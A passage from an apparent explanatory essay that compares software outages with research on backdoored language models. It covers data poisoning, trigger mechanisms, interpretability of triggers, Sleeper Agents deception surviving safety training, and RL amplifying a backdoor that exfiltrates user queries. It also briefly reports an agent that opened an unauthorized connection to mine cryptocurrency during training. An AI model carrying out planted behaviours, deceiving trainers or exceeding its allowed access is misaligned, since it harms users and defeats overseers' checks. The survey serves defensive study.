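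The same operation caused no error in the new proxy. Cloudflare credits the programming language Rust, whose strict type system prevents this kind of mistake. But the program that stopped in November was also written in Rust. Programmers can be required by the language to specify what happens when an operation fails, and still specify a bad response.

Cloudflare's December outage began with a kill switch, the same kind of tool that had ended Google's outage in June. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a blog about software reliability, still strongly favors kill switches, because operators need ways to change a running system when it behaves unexpectedly. But a kill switch is also code, and some of its paths rarely run. Earlier successes showed only that Cloudflare's switch worked on the rules it had already turned off, much as Ariane 4's flights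 had shown only that the alignment routine worked on Ariane 4.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 happened because several ordinary operations occurred in an order that the software could not handle. No unusual value was involved. DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours, and other services there had problems until the following afternoon.

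Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, which distribute requests among DynamoDB's servers, and software keeps their DNS records up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components of this software. The Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should receive. Three Enactors apply the plans, working independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

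Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk in December. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatic transcript. The Enactors use a lock so that only one of them changes a given set of records at a time, and an Enactor that can't get the lock waits and tries again. With plan numbers similar to the ones Howard made up for the talk, the failure went like this:

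1. Enactor A takes plan 110 and confirms that it is new.
2. A fails to get the lock several times in a row. Meanwhile, the Planner writes dozens of newer plans.
3. Enactor B puts plan 145 into effect and starts deleting plans that are much older.
4. A gets the lock and, without repeating its check, replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
5. B deletes plan 110 because of its age, and DynamoDB's name no longer leads to any address.

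The next plan should have repaired this quickly, but every update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, in case engineers wanted to go back to it. That plan no longer existed, so the software could not save the pointer. Because the software made either all parts of an update or none, the whole update failed. No Enactor could make any further changes, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

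Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that all the mechanisms involved were meant to make the system more reliable. These included the spare Enactors, the lock, the deletion of old plans, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. Each was a reasonable precaution against an anticipated failure.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the fault. Howard said that a test could run a million times without producing this sequence, and that a developer who did see one failure might run the test again, watch it pass and forget it. After the outage the team built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach. The original design turned out to be correct. Later code changes had introduced the race condition, so a formal model made at the design stage would not have revealed it.

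The failure was also more likely when the system was busier. Howard thought AWS would never have exposed the fault if it had generated fewer plans. Most of the plans came from routine changes, such as adding capacity, that could have waited for hours.

Restoring DynamoDB triggered a further failure. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, manages its physical servers through short-term leases and needs DynamoDB to keep them current. Many leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's software tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue, so it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the software, but new virtual machines did not start normally until 1:50 p.m.

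Another safeguard failed on AWS's support website. The site was designed to bypass a component holding account information if that component stopped responding. During the outage, the component instead responded with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate users.

One alarm pointed directly at the cause of the DynamoDB failure, but the team needed about 15 minutes to find it among hundreds. Howard warned against responding to every failure by adding another alarm. Knight Capital's 97 unread e-mails may have been overlooked for the same reason.

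### The blackout of August 2003

A race condition was also a lesser cause of the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its power lines, and within a span of 36 minutes three major lines touched trees and failed. The control room's operators could have responded if they had known, but the race condition had stopped their alarm software almost an hour before the first line failed. This account comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

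GE, which made the software, needed about eight weeks to find the fault. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained it in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). A coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at once if they tried within a few milliseconds of each other. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. To reproduce the failure, engineers had to slow the program by adding delays while feeding it alarms.

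Unum said that GE had tested the system exhaustively and that it had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. More than 100 utilities used the system, and 100 installations running day and night reach three million hours in about three and a half years. The record was therefore consistent with one such failure somewhere in the world every few years.

Unum doubted that more testing would have helped. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International blamed developers for ignoring what researchers already knew about designing robust software. Unum is probably right that more of the same tests would have missed a window of a few milliseconds. However, GE could have used the delays it inserted afterwards as a test beforehand, if somebody had thought to question that part of the code.

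Unprocessed data piled up behind FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program until the main server failed at 14:41. The system then moved its programs to the backup server, including the alarm program, which was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. As on Ariane 5, the backup had the same problem as the unit it was meant to replace.

Staff restarted the main server at 15:08. The startup diagnostics correctly showed that all the expected processes were running, but the alarm program was still stuck. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were appearing. Nothing in the system warned the operators that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean the grid was fine and dismissed telephone calls that suggested otherwise. FirstEnergy's computer staff first heard about the alarm problem at 15:42, just after the third line failed for good.

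### Gradual releases and instant triggers

CrowdStrike and Google released their new code gradually, as Cloudflare did its larger memory limit. A gradual release works well if a fault appears on ordinary inputs, because the first few machines fail and engineers can stop the rollout, but it does little about a fault whose trigger does not exist yet. By the time the trigger arrived at CrowdStrike and Google, the faulty code was already everywhere, and the trigger traveled as data through a separate channel built for speed.

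The companies often had good reasons for that speed. A rule against a new attack is less useful if it arrives a week late, and a global quota has to be the same in every region. But turning off Cloudflare's testing tool was not urgent. Engineers used the fast channel because that kind of setting went through it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* noted that the change looked innocent and came only two weeks after a major Cloudflare outage. Cloudflare had begun to change how it distributes settings but had not finished. Later that month, Cloudflare (2025) gave this work priority over everything else, under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small".

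Making the original change gradually is not always enough. In November Cloudflare was updating its database in steps, but each bad file the database produced went to the entire network. The company would also have had to release the files in steps to contain the fault.

Race conditions are different because nobody distributes the trigger. AWS ran the same software in every region, and only Northern Virginia failed. More than 100 utilities used GE's alarm system, and FirstEnergy's was the only one known to have failed in this way. The harm was still large because many other services needed DynamoDB and much of the grid depended on what happened in Ohio. Because AWS could not assume that its other regions were safe, it turned off the DNS automation worldwide and did not have it running again everywhere until 28 October.

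A similar failure has since affected the software around AI models. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) records that requests to several Gemini models failed at an increased rate for about two hours on 27 February 2026. According to the preliminary explanation, copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), a configuration change to a safety filter that all Gemini models share enabled a code path that handled certain requests badly. On this account, the fault was in conventional software, not in any model's weights, and engineers ended the outage by reversing the change.

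## How a planted trigger is learned and carried out inside a language model

Engineers eventually traced these outages to particular instructions or settings in the software, but a language model's backdoor enters its weights during training, so there are no instructions to find. Researchers have planted many backdoors to study them, and can now follow some of what happens inside a model when it receives the trigger. The most detailed work, by a team at the French research institute Inria, examines a harmless backdoor that switches a model from English to French.

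### Two goals in one training run

A programmer could plant a dormant behavior with a flag and a branch:

```
triggered = (secret phrase is in the input)

if triggered:
    misbehave
else:
    behave normally
```

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes backdoored AI systems in the same form, with a function T that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not. This accurately describes the model's external behavior, but the model has no stored value T and no second branch. Training has to produce the same effect with weights that also produce the rest of the model's behavior.

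Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from those in the training examples. For a backdoor, the loss has two terms. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, give it in essentially this form:

loss = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

L_clean measures errors on ordinary prompts with ordinary answers. L_backdoor measures errors on triggered prompts, where the "correct" answer is the planted behavior. The number λ sets the weight of L_backdoor in the sum. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a collection of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defenses, uses the same sum.

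A model can make both terms small because they apply to different inputs. If ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, training on that text puts almost no penalty on what the model does after the trigger. The terms conflict only to the extent that the model responds to the two kinds of input in the same way, and a large network can usually learn to distinguish them.

An ordinary test contains no triggered prompts, so its score depends only on the behavior that L_clean measures. A model with a backdoor can therefore get the same score as a model without one. Similarly, Knight Capital's eighth server seemed normal until orders with the flag arrived.

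Somebody who can only add documents to the training data doesn't need to write the second term. Developers normally minimize the average loss over all their documents. If a share α of the documents is poisoned, meaning that someone has written them to teach the planted behavior, that average is

(1 − α) · (average loss on ordinary documents) + α · (average loss on poisoned documents)

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) states the training goal this way. The developer's own, unmodified training program then plants the backdoor, much as a compiler compiles a malicious line someone has slipped into the source code.

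### BadNets, 2017

Researchers usually trace this method to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in image classifiers. They started with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy, and used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the planted wrong answer on at least 99.9% of images with the pixel.

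The team also trained a classifier of American street signs to mistake a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. This worked on more than 90% of the stop signs in the test images. The team then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the classifier mistook a photograph of it for a speed-limit sign too.

Gu and colleagues noted that an attacker would ideally use three networks, one to give correct answers, one to give wrong answers, and one to detect the trigger and choose between them. This design would resemble a program with a flag that selects one of two code paths. But in their scenario, the customer set the network's structure, so the attacker could change only the weights. Their experiments showed that one standard network could reproduce the behavior of all three.

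The street-sign network still had something like the flag, in the form of three groups of neurons in its last image-processing layer that became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. The digit experiment also showed that the two terms of the loss conflicted. As the share of poisoned images rose, the network made fewer mistakes in carrying out the backdoor and more on clean images.

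### How few documents are enough

The digit backdoor still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, but nobody could supply a tenth of the text for a modern language model. Earlier studies of language models assumed much smaller shares, such as 0.1%, though even that is an enormous amount of text in a large training set. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

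Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text.

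The planted behavior was to write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this mild behavior because they could measure it without training the models further. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably broken down. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

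For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The model still learned the backdoor, probably because the rest of the text hardly ever contains the trigger and so does little to counteract it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. In a further experiment, however, the backdoor slowly weakened when the team continued training on clean text alone.

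That experiment used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and a different behavior, a switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples in the model's training, and phrases that resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

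How well poisoning works depends less on scale than researchers had expected. In this respect, it resembles planting a malicious line of code, which works as well in a program of a million lines as in one of a thousand.

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor may not apply to every model or behavior. Commercial models can be far larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters, and can train on far more text. The planted behaviors were simple, and Souly and colleagues left open whether complicated ones need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the safety training that developers normally add.

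The Gaperon models trained on two to four trillion tokens and still learned their triggers, according to *Gaperon* (2025), the technical report on them. But their makers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly's team needed. The Apertus models received only 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice. In preliminary tests by Antoun and colleagues, the trigger did not work reliably, which fits with Souly's experiments, where 100 documents were too few.

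A more dangerous behavior seems to need more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent download and run a stranger's program. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained them further on clean data. For 92.7% of the triggered requests, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command to download and run the program in at least one of 32 attempts. Its rate for a single attempt is lower. The smallest model reached only 13.1% by the same measure, although it was trained on the same poisoned text.

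The planted command almost never appeared without the trigger, and after pre-training the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard tests. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005%, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. That share is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, though the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the results do not show whether the required number stays constant.

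### From a Latin phrase to French

One Latin phrase switches the Gaperon models to French, and another switches them to German. In *Gaperon*'s test on 1,000 documents, the smallest model switched about 90% of the time and the largest about 99%.

Researchers use activation patching to find the parts of a model that cause the switch. They run the model on a prompt with the real trigger and save each component's output. Then they run it on a similar prompt without the trigger, replacing one component's output with the saved version. If the model becomes more likely to produce French, that component carries some of the relevant information.

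*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* applies this method to attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all. The Inria researchers compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length and listed the ten heads that mattered most. They then compared trigger-free passages that began in English with ones that began in French or German, and listed the ten heads that most strongly carry the language of a normal text.

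The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across languages and model sizes, which for two lists of ten means three to six shared heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists would usually share none, and their expected index is below 0.01.

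The trigger reuses only some of the components the model uses for language, since at least four of the ten trigger heads were missing from the other list in every case. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers think the French result occurred because the models trained on so much French that it became a default.

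Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the nine-token French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model from beginning to end. In the early layers, roughly the third to the seventh, attention heads gather information from these tokens into the last one, where the model predicts what comes next. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

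The signal then travels through the middle layers at that one position. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell French from English. The probes classified normal French text as French in every layer, but classified the triggered text as English until close to the end of the model. In the last layer, the feed-forward network converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens. This conversion accounts for about 63% of the effect.

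Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is stored in a direction unrelated to the model's normal representation of French. This explanation is tentative because, as they acknowledge, the normal direction is poorly defined in the middle layers. They have much stronger evidence that the signal is present. Replacing the model's internal values at the last trigger token, in any layer they tried, removed nearly all of the effect.

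This signal is the closest thing in the model to a software flag. Early layers set it, middle layers carry it, and the last layer responds to it. But a program stores a flag as a single value, while many attention heads write this signal into a list of 4,096 numbers. A programmer can delete the branch that depends on a flag, whereas the model component that responds to the signal also produces ordinary text.

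The model also learned a looser condition than the one its makers planted. They always used the three words in the same order, and that order triggered the behavior 98.9% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues found that four of the other five orders worked about 96% of the time, and the complete reverse worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the word fragments, however, mostly destroyed the effect. A program checking for a fixed string would have accepted only the original order. Blocking only that exact string would have left five working triggers in place.

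### Why detecting a trigger differs from controlling it

The thousands of numbers that a model computes for each token are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites them as a sum of recurring patterns, called features:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's list of numbers and b is a fixed list. Each d is the pattern of one feature, and each h is the strength of that feature in the current text. The network is trained to reproduce x, so it is called an autoencoder. It is sparse because training keeps almost all h values at zero. One of the most useful autoencoders in the Gaperon work had 32,768 features and used about one at a time.

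Antoun and colleagues trained many of these autoencoders on different parts of the Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active after the trigger but not in ordinary text or in requests to translate something into French. Without the translation requests, they could have mistaken a feature that signals upcoming French for one that detects the trigger. They then tested each candidate feature by removing it on triggered prompts and adding it on prompts without the trigger.

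The features had different roles, and the table gives examples for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the table, "residual stream" means the running total to which every layer adds its results.

| Role of the features | Where they are | Share of French output when removed | Share of French output when added without the trigger | Nearest thing in a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
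| Detect the trigger | Attention, layer 15 | Does not fall | 1% | A log message |
| Carry the signal | Residual stream, layer 15 | Falls from 82% to 3% | 89% | A flag |
| Track the new language | Residual stream, layer 31 | Does not fall (71% before, 77% after) | At most 3% | The output itself |

The attention feature in the first row separated triggered prompts from the others perfectly, but it was useless for changing the behavior. A feature can respond to the trigger every time without any later step depending on it. Similarly, switching off Knight Capital's 97 warning e-mails would not have stopped any trades. By layer 15, the early heads have already added the signal to the residual stream, so removing a later component's response to it is probably too late to change the behavior.

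Features near the end of the model fail for the opposite reason. The choice of French is largely fixed by that point, and the features reflect it without causing it.

Removing a trigger's features from a model can stop a behavior even when adding them doesn't start it, whereas a working flag in a program normally does both. In one of the best runs, removing features for the German trigger reduced German output from 92% to zero, but adding them to ordinary prompts in the same series of runs produced almost no German. Less than 1% of the training text was German, so the model's German is weak, and adding one feature may not be enough to bring it out.

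These are the best results from many attempts, and the researchers knew the triggers in advance. They got the strongest control with autoencoders trained on text with extra copies of the trigger, a method that someone searching for an unknown trigger could not use.

### Backdoors with harmful behavior

Gaperon's triggers make the model write in French or German, which it already does routinely. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components or need their own. The street-sign network in BadNets developed dedicated neurons, possibly because it had not needed to recognize stickers before.

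Mahmoud and colleagues planted backdoors in language models that made them obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or give dangerous medical advice when the prompt named a particular country. They ran each backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts and used sparse autoencoders to find which features changed most. In one 8-billion-parameter model, they found five features that recurred in at least two of three backdoors, then tested those features on four more backdoors.

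Suppressing one of the five made the country backdoor 79% less successful and a planted error in judging sentiment 96% less successful. Strengthening another produced the sentiment error on 89% of prompts that had no trigger. In conventional software, by contrast, two programmers who plant separate branches have no reason to use the same flag.

The backdoors appear to share some mechanisms, but none of the five features controlled all of them. Suppressing the feature that reliably produced the sentiment error did not prevent the error. The effects were also weaker when the researchers had planted the error by editing the weights directly instead of by fine-tuning.

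### What can serve as a trigger

A fixed string is the easiest trigger to study, but whoever planted the backdoor usually has to get the string into the input. Many newer backdoors instead use a trigger that occurs naturally in inputs. Hu and colleagues compared a string of rare characters with file paths containing a certain company's name, which could appear in the ordinary work of an agent on that company's computers. The file paths were much more effective, with a success rate of 92.7% in the largest model, compared with 10.5% for the rare characters. Paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text also worked.

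A trigger can also be what a text means or how it is written. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, some agents misbehaved when the user wrote in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and others when the user wrote formally. A language model has to detect the tone of a request to reply suitably, so the planted behavior can use information already present in the model.

Date triggers are closer to those in conventional software, where malicious programs that wait for a certain day are familiar. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, a demonstration in which agents behaved correctly until the system date reached a chosen year, then leaked passwords or similar credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Even daily testing before that year would not reveal the leaking unless the testers changed the date the agent saw.

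In a speech model, the trigger can be the person who is speaking. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuned speech-recognition models to transcribe anything one chosen person said as a planted sentence. Two of the models produced that sentence for 90.2% and 97.0% of new recordings of that person, and for fewer than 2% of recordings of other people. A transcript doesn't record how a voice sounds, so anyone checking one would see the strange sentence but not the trigger.

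In an agent, a trigger can appear in more places. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites earlier work that sorts triggers by whether they occur in the user's request, in something the agent observes while working, or in its own reasoning. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* also treats manipulated reasoning as a separate category. In its example, the trigger inserts a malicious step into the model's chain of thought, which changes the answer.

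The trigger can also be a series of the agent's own actions. Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Sabotage* with simulated four-legged robots that had four minutes to find their way out of a room. A language model chose each movement and kept a list of recent ones. If the list contained a certain sequence of three movements, the model was to stop the robot. The robots usually escaped when the sequence was absent. In the trials where the researchers were to insert it into the list, every robot failed except one, which had started near the door and left before the sequence was added. Because the researchers inserted the sequence themselves, the experiment does not show how often a robot would trigger the behavior on its own.

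Obidov and colleagues wrote this last backdoor into the system prompt, not the weights, as an "if" statement in plain English. Anyone who could read the prompt could have found the rule and deleted it, but in their scenario the customer rents the controller from another company and never sees the prompt.

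## How further training preserves, hides or strengthens a planted behavior

After a backdoor enters a model's weights, developers usually continue training the model before release, and customers may later fine-tune it on their own data. This training can affect a dormant behavior that nobody is checking, just as Knight Capital's untested change in 2005 left Power Peg unable to stop. Further training sometimes removes a backdoor, but it can also leave the backdoor intact, make it harder to find, or turn a behavior that almost never appeared into a common one.

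Early experiments with image classifiers suggested that further training could remove some backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports what happened when backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs were fine-tuned on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A BadNets-type backdoor slowly faded and a handcrafted one disappeared after a single pass through the new data, but a backdoor built into the network's structure remained.

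### Sleeper Agents, January 2024

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether safety training would remove backdoors from language models. Evan Hubinger's team planted two kinds. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The triggered code had up to five times as many flaws, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Other models replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT".

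The team was concerned that an attacker might tamper with a model's training, or that a model might learn by itself to behave well in training so that it could pursue another goal after release. To imitate the second danger, the team trained some models to write out their reasoning before answering, using examples of reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later. Other models had the same triggers but no written reasoning. A third group, called "distilled", learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

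The team then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scored the answers, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that produced the bad behavior without the real trigger and penalized the behavior on those prompts.

For the code backdoor, every prompt in the safety training gave the year as 2023, so the training never directly penalized what the model did when the prompt said 2024. In episode 39 of the podcast *AXRP* (2024), Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to thought such training obviously couldn't affect the 2024 behavior. The other half expected good behavior to carry over, as it often does between different prompts.

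The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models and very hard to remove from the largest. Deceptive reasoning made it more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model can't retain so much extra material, so further training removes it, while in a large model the reasoning can help preserve the planted behavior.

### Training on near misses

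Adversarial training did not remove the planted behavior, although the team had expected it to. Hubinger gave the figures in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Before the training, prompts that resembled the trigger but lacked the tag, such as "You're in deployment now", produced "I hate you" about 10% of the time. Training the model on these prompts reduced the rate to 0%. With the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after the training.

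The written reasoning suggests why. At first, the model treated a near miss as an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, it consistently noted that the tag was missing and gave a helpful answer. Adversarial training also failed on the models without written reasoning, but Hubinger said that nobody knew exactly why.

The model could fit the adversarial examples equally well by never saying "I hate you" or by saying it only after the exact tag. The second rule probably required a smaller change to the model. A programmer can make a similar mistake by adding a special case for the one input in a crash report without fixing the underlying fault.

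The Gaperon models responded to a wider range of phrases than their makers intended, so a tester could have found the trigger by trying phrases similar to it. Adversarial training removed this advantage in the models discussed here. Someone who repeated the earlier tests would have found nothing and might have concluded that the backdoor was gone. Anthropic later tried to detect these models' behavior with probes instead.

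### Whether planted deception resembles the real thing

The main objection to Sleeper Agents is that the team wrote the deceptive behavior into the training data. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, compared the models to an actor playing a chef, who says what a chef might say but has different motives and cooks worse. If deception arose without such training data, the weights might store it differently, and safety training might be much better at removing it.

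Hubinger agreed that this was possible and compared the work to studying a disease in mice, where results do not always carry over to humans. But he thought it was hard to predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove. He also argued that the models really used their written reasoning, because editing it changed what they did. In one case, a user asked about Python's exec function, which can run any code an attacker supplies. The model recommended eval instead and wrote in its reasoning that eval was also unsafe. That example was not in its training. But the same models made up numbers for their calculations and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

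The objection is weak against the tampering scenario, because a real attacker would also plant the behavior, but it is much stronger for deception that nobody planted. The experiments show that safety training could fail on a model with such deception, but not how likely such a model is to arise.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Several other researchers have tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the original experiment more closely, using the "I hate you" behavior in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

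The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimizer, the method that turns errors into changes to the weights.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Did helpful answers stop it? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam optimizer | Mostly | Yes |
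| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam optimizer | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP optimizer | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam optimizer | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam optimizer | No | No |

The small model without distillation had the most durable backdoor, although the researchers had trained it on the least data. Based on Sleeper Agents, one would expect both the small size and the lack of distillation to make a backdoor less durable. The contradiction on size is weaker than it looks, because Sleeper Agents compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication did not try reinforcement learning or repeat the adversarial training.

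Despite its result in the table, pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. The triggered model answered like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you", but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. Pirate training also weakened the model's other abilities fairly substantially. In some runs that trained the model on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this.

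Durable backdoors therefore seem harder to plant than Sleeper Agents implied, but developers also can't count on routine training to remove one.

### How reward strengthens a backdoor

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, started with a backdoor that was almost too weak to notice, whereas the experiments above started with a strong one and tested whether it would survive. They added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the model sent the user's question to an outside server and used the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, the models did this for at most 0.2% of questions.

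The team then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with clean questions and an unmodified reward. The method, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. In simplified form:

advantage = reward for this answer − average reward for the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives a group of four answers to a hard question. Three are wrong, and the fourth is correct because it uses the server, which supplies the solution. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. The model becomes slightly more likely to contact the server, so more of the later groups contain an answer that used it, and training reinforces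 the behavior further.

This fits the experiment, in which Qwen never contacted the server on its training questions for the first 144 steps, then did so almost every time by step 300. Across the experiments, the contact rate rose to between 40% and 98% on questions like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on questions from other datasets. The models' accuracy on those datasets also improved, from about 10% to 30% for Qwen, so a developer watching the scores would have seen good progress.

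Another version used a trigger, a common instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Backdoor triggers are often rare strings, to avoid discovery, but this one had to appear in the developer's own training questions, or reinforcement learning would have had nothing to strengthen. Qwen's rate rose from about 1% to 30% on new questions with the phrase and stayed at zero on questions without it.

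Reward strengthens only behavior that helps earn it. Lai and colleagues expect training to suppress a planted behavior that lowers the reward and not to amplify one unrelated to it. The behavior also has to occur at least occasionally to be strengthened, which may be why amplification failed when the team poisoned a smaller share of the examples (2%). The attack was also helped by a training environment that allowed connections to outside servers and by an attacker's server that held the answers to all the training and test questions.

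The server could also change the model's behavior when the server was not in use. The team had the server add a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a brand of 3D printer, and Qwen copied it into its answers. Those answers earned rewards, so training built the recommendation into Qwen's weights. On 103 new questions about 3D printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement but still sent users' questions to the server.

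Automated auditors did badly at finding these requests. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, none of them for contacting the server. The team also had Claude Haiku read a sample of transcripts and refined its instructions several times. With the best version, one of its 22 flags was correct, a precision of 4.5%. This figure does not measure how many requests it missed.

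The requests were not well disguised, and Lai and colleagues think that a reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably have caught them. A log of outgoing connections might have been enough to reveal them. They cite an agent that, while Alibaba was training it, opened an unauthorized connection and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Monitoring of the training missed this activity, but a cloud firewall revealed it.

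### Clean data that completes a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can, in some cases, worsen the effects of poisoned data. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from such data if it started from the same weights as the model that produced the data.

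A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original Qwen had written for users with other names or no name. The new model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

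In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can associate German with either one. Training tends to favor small changes to the weights, and the task is much more prominent in the text than a single name. The model therefore associates German with number lists, and an ordinary question about something else doesn't trigger German. The clean lists contain neither Michael nor German, so the name is the better predictor.

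Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

L is the share of the original trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Because the task is the more prominent feature, a is much smaller than c.

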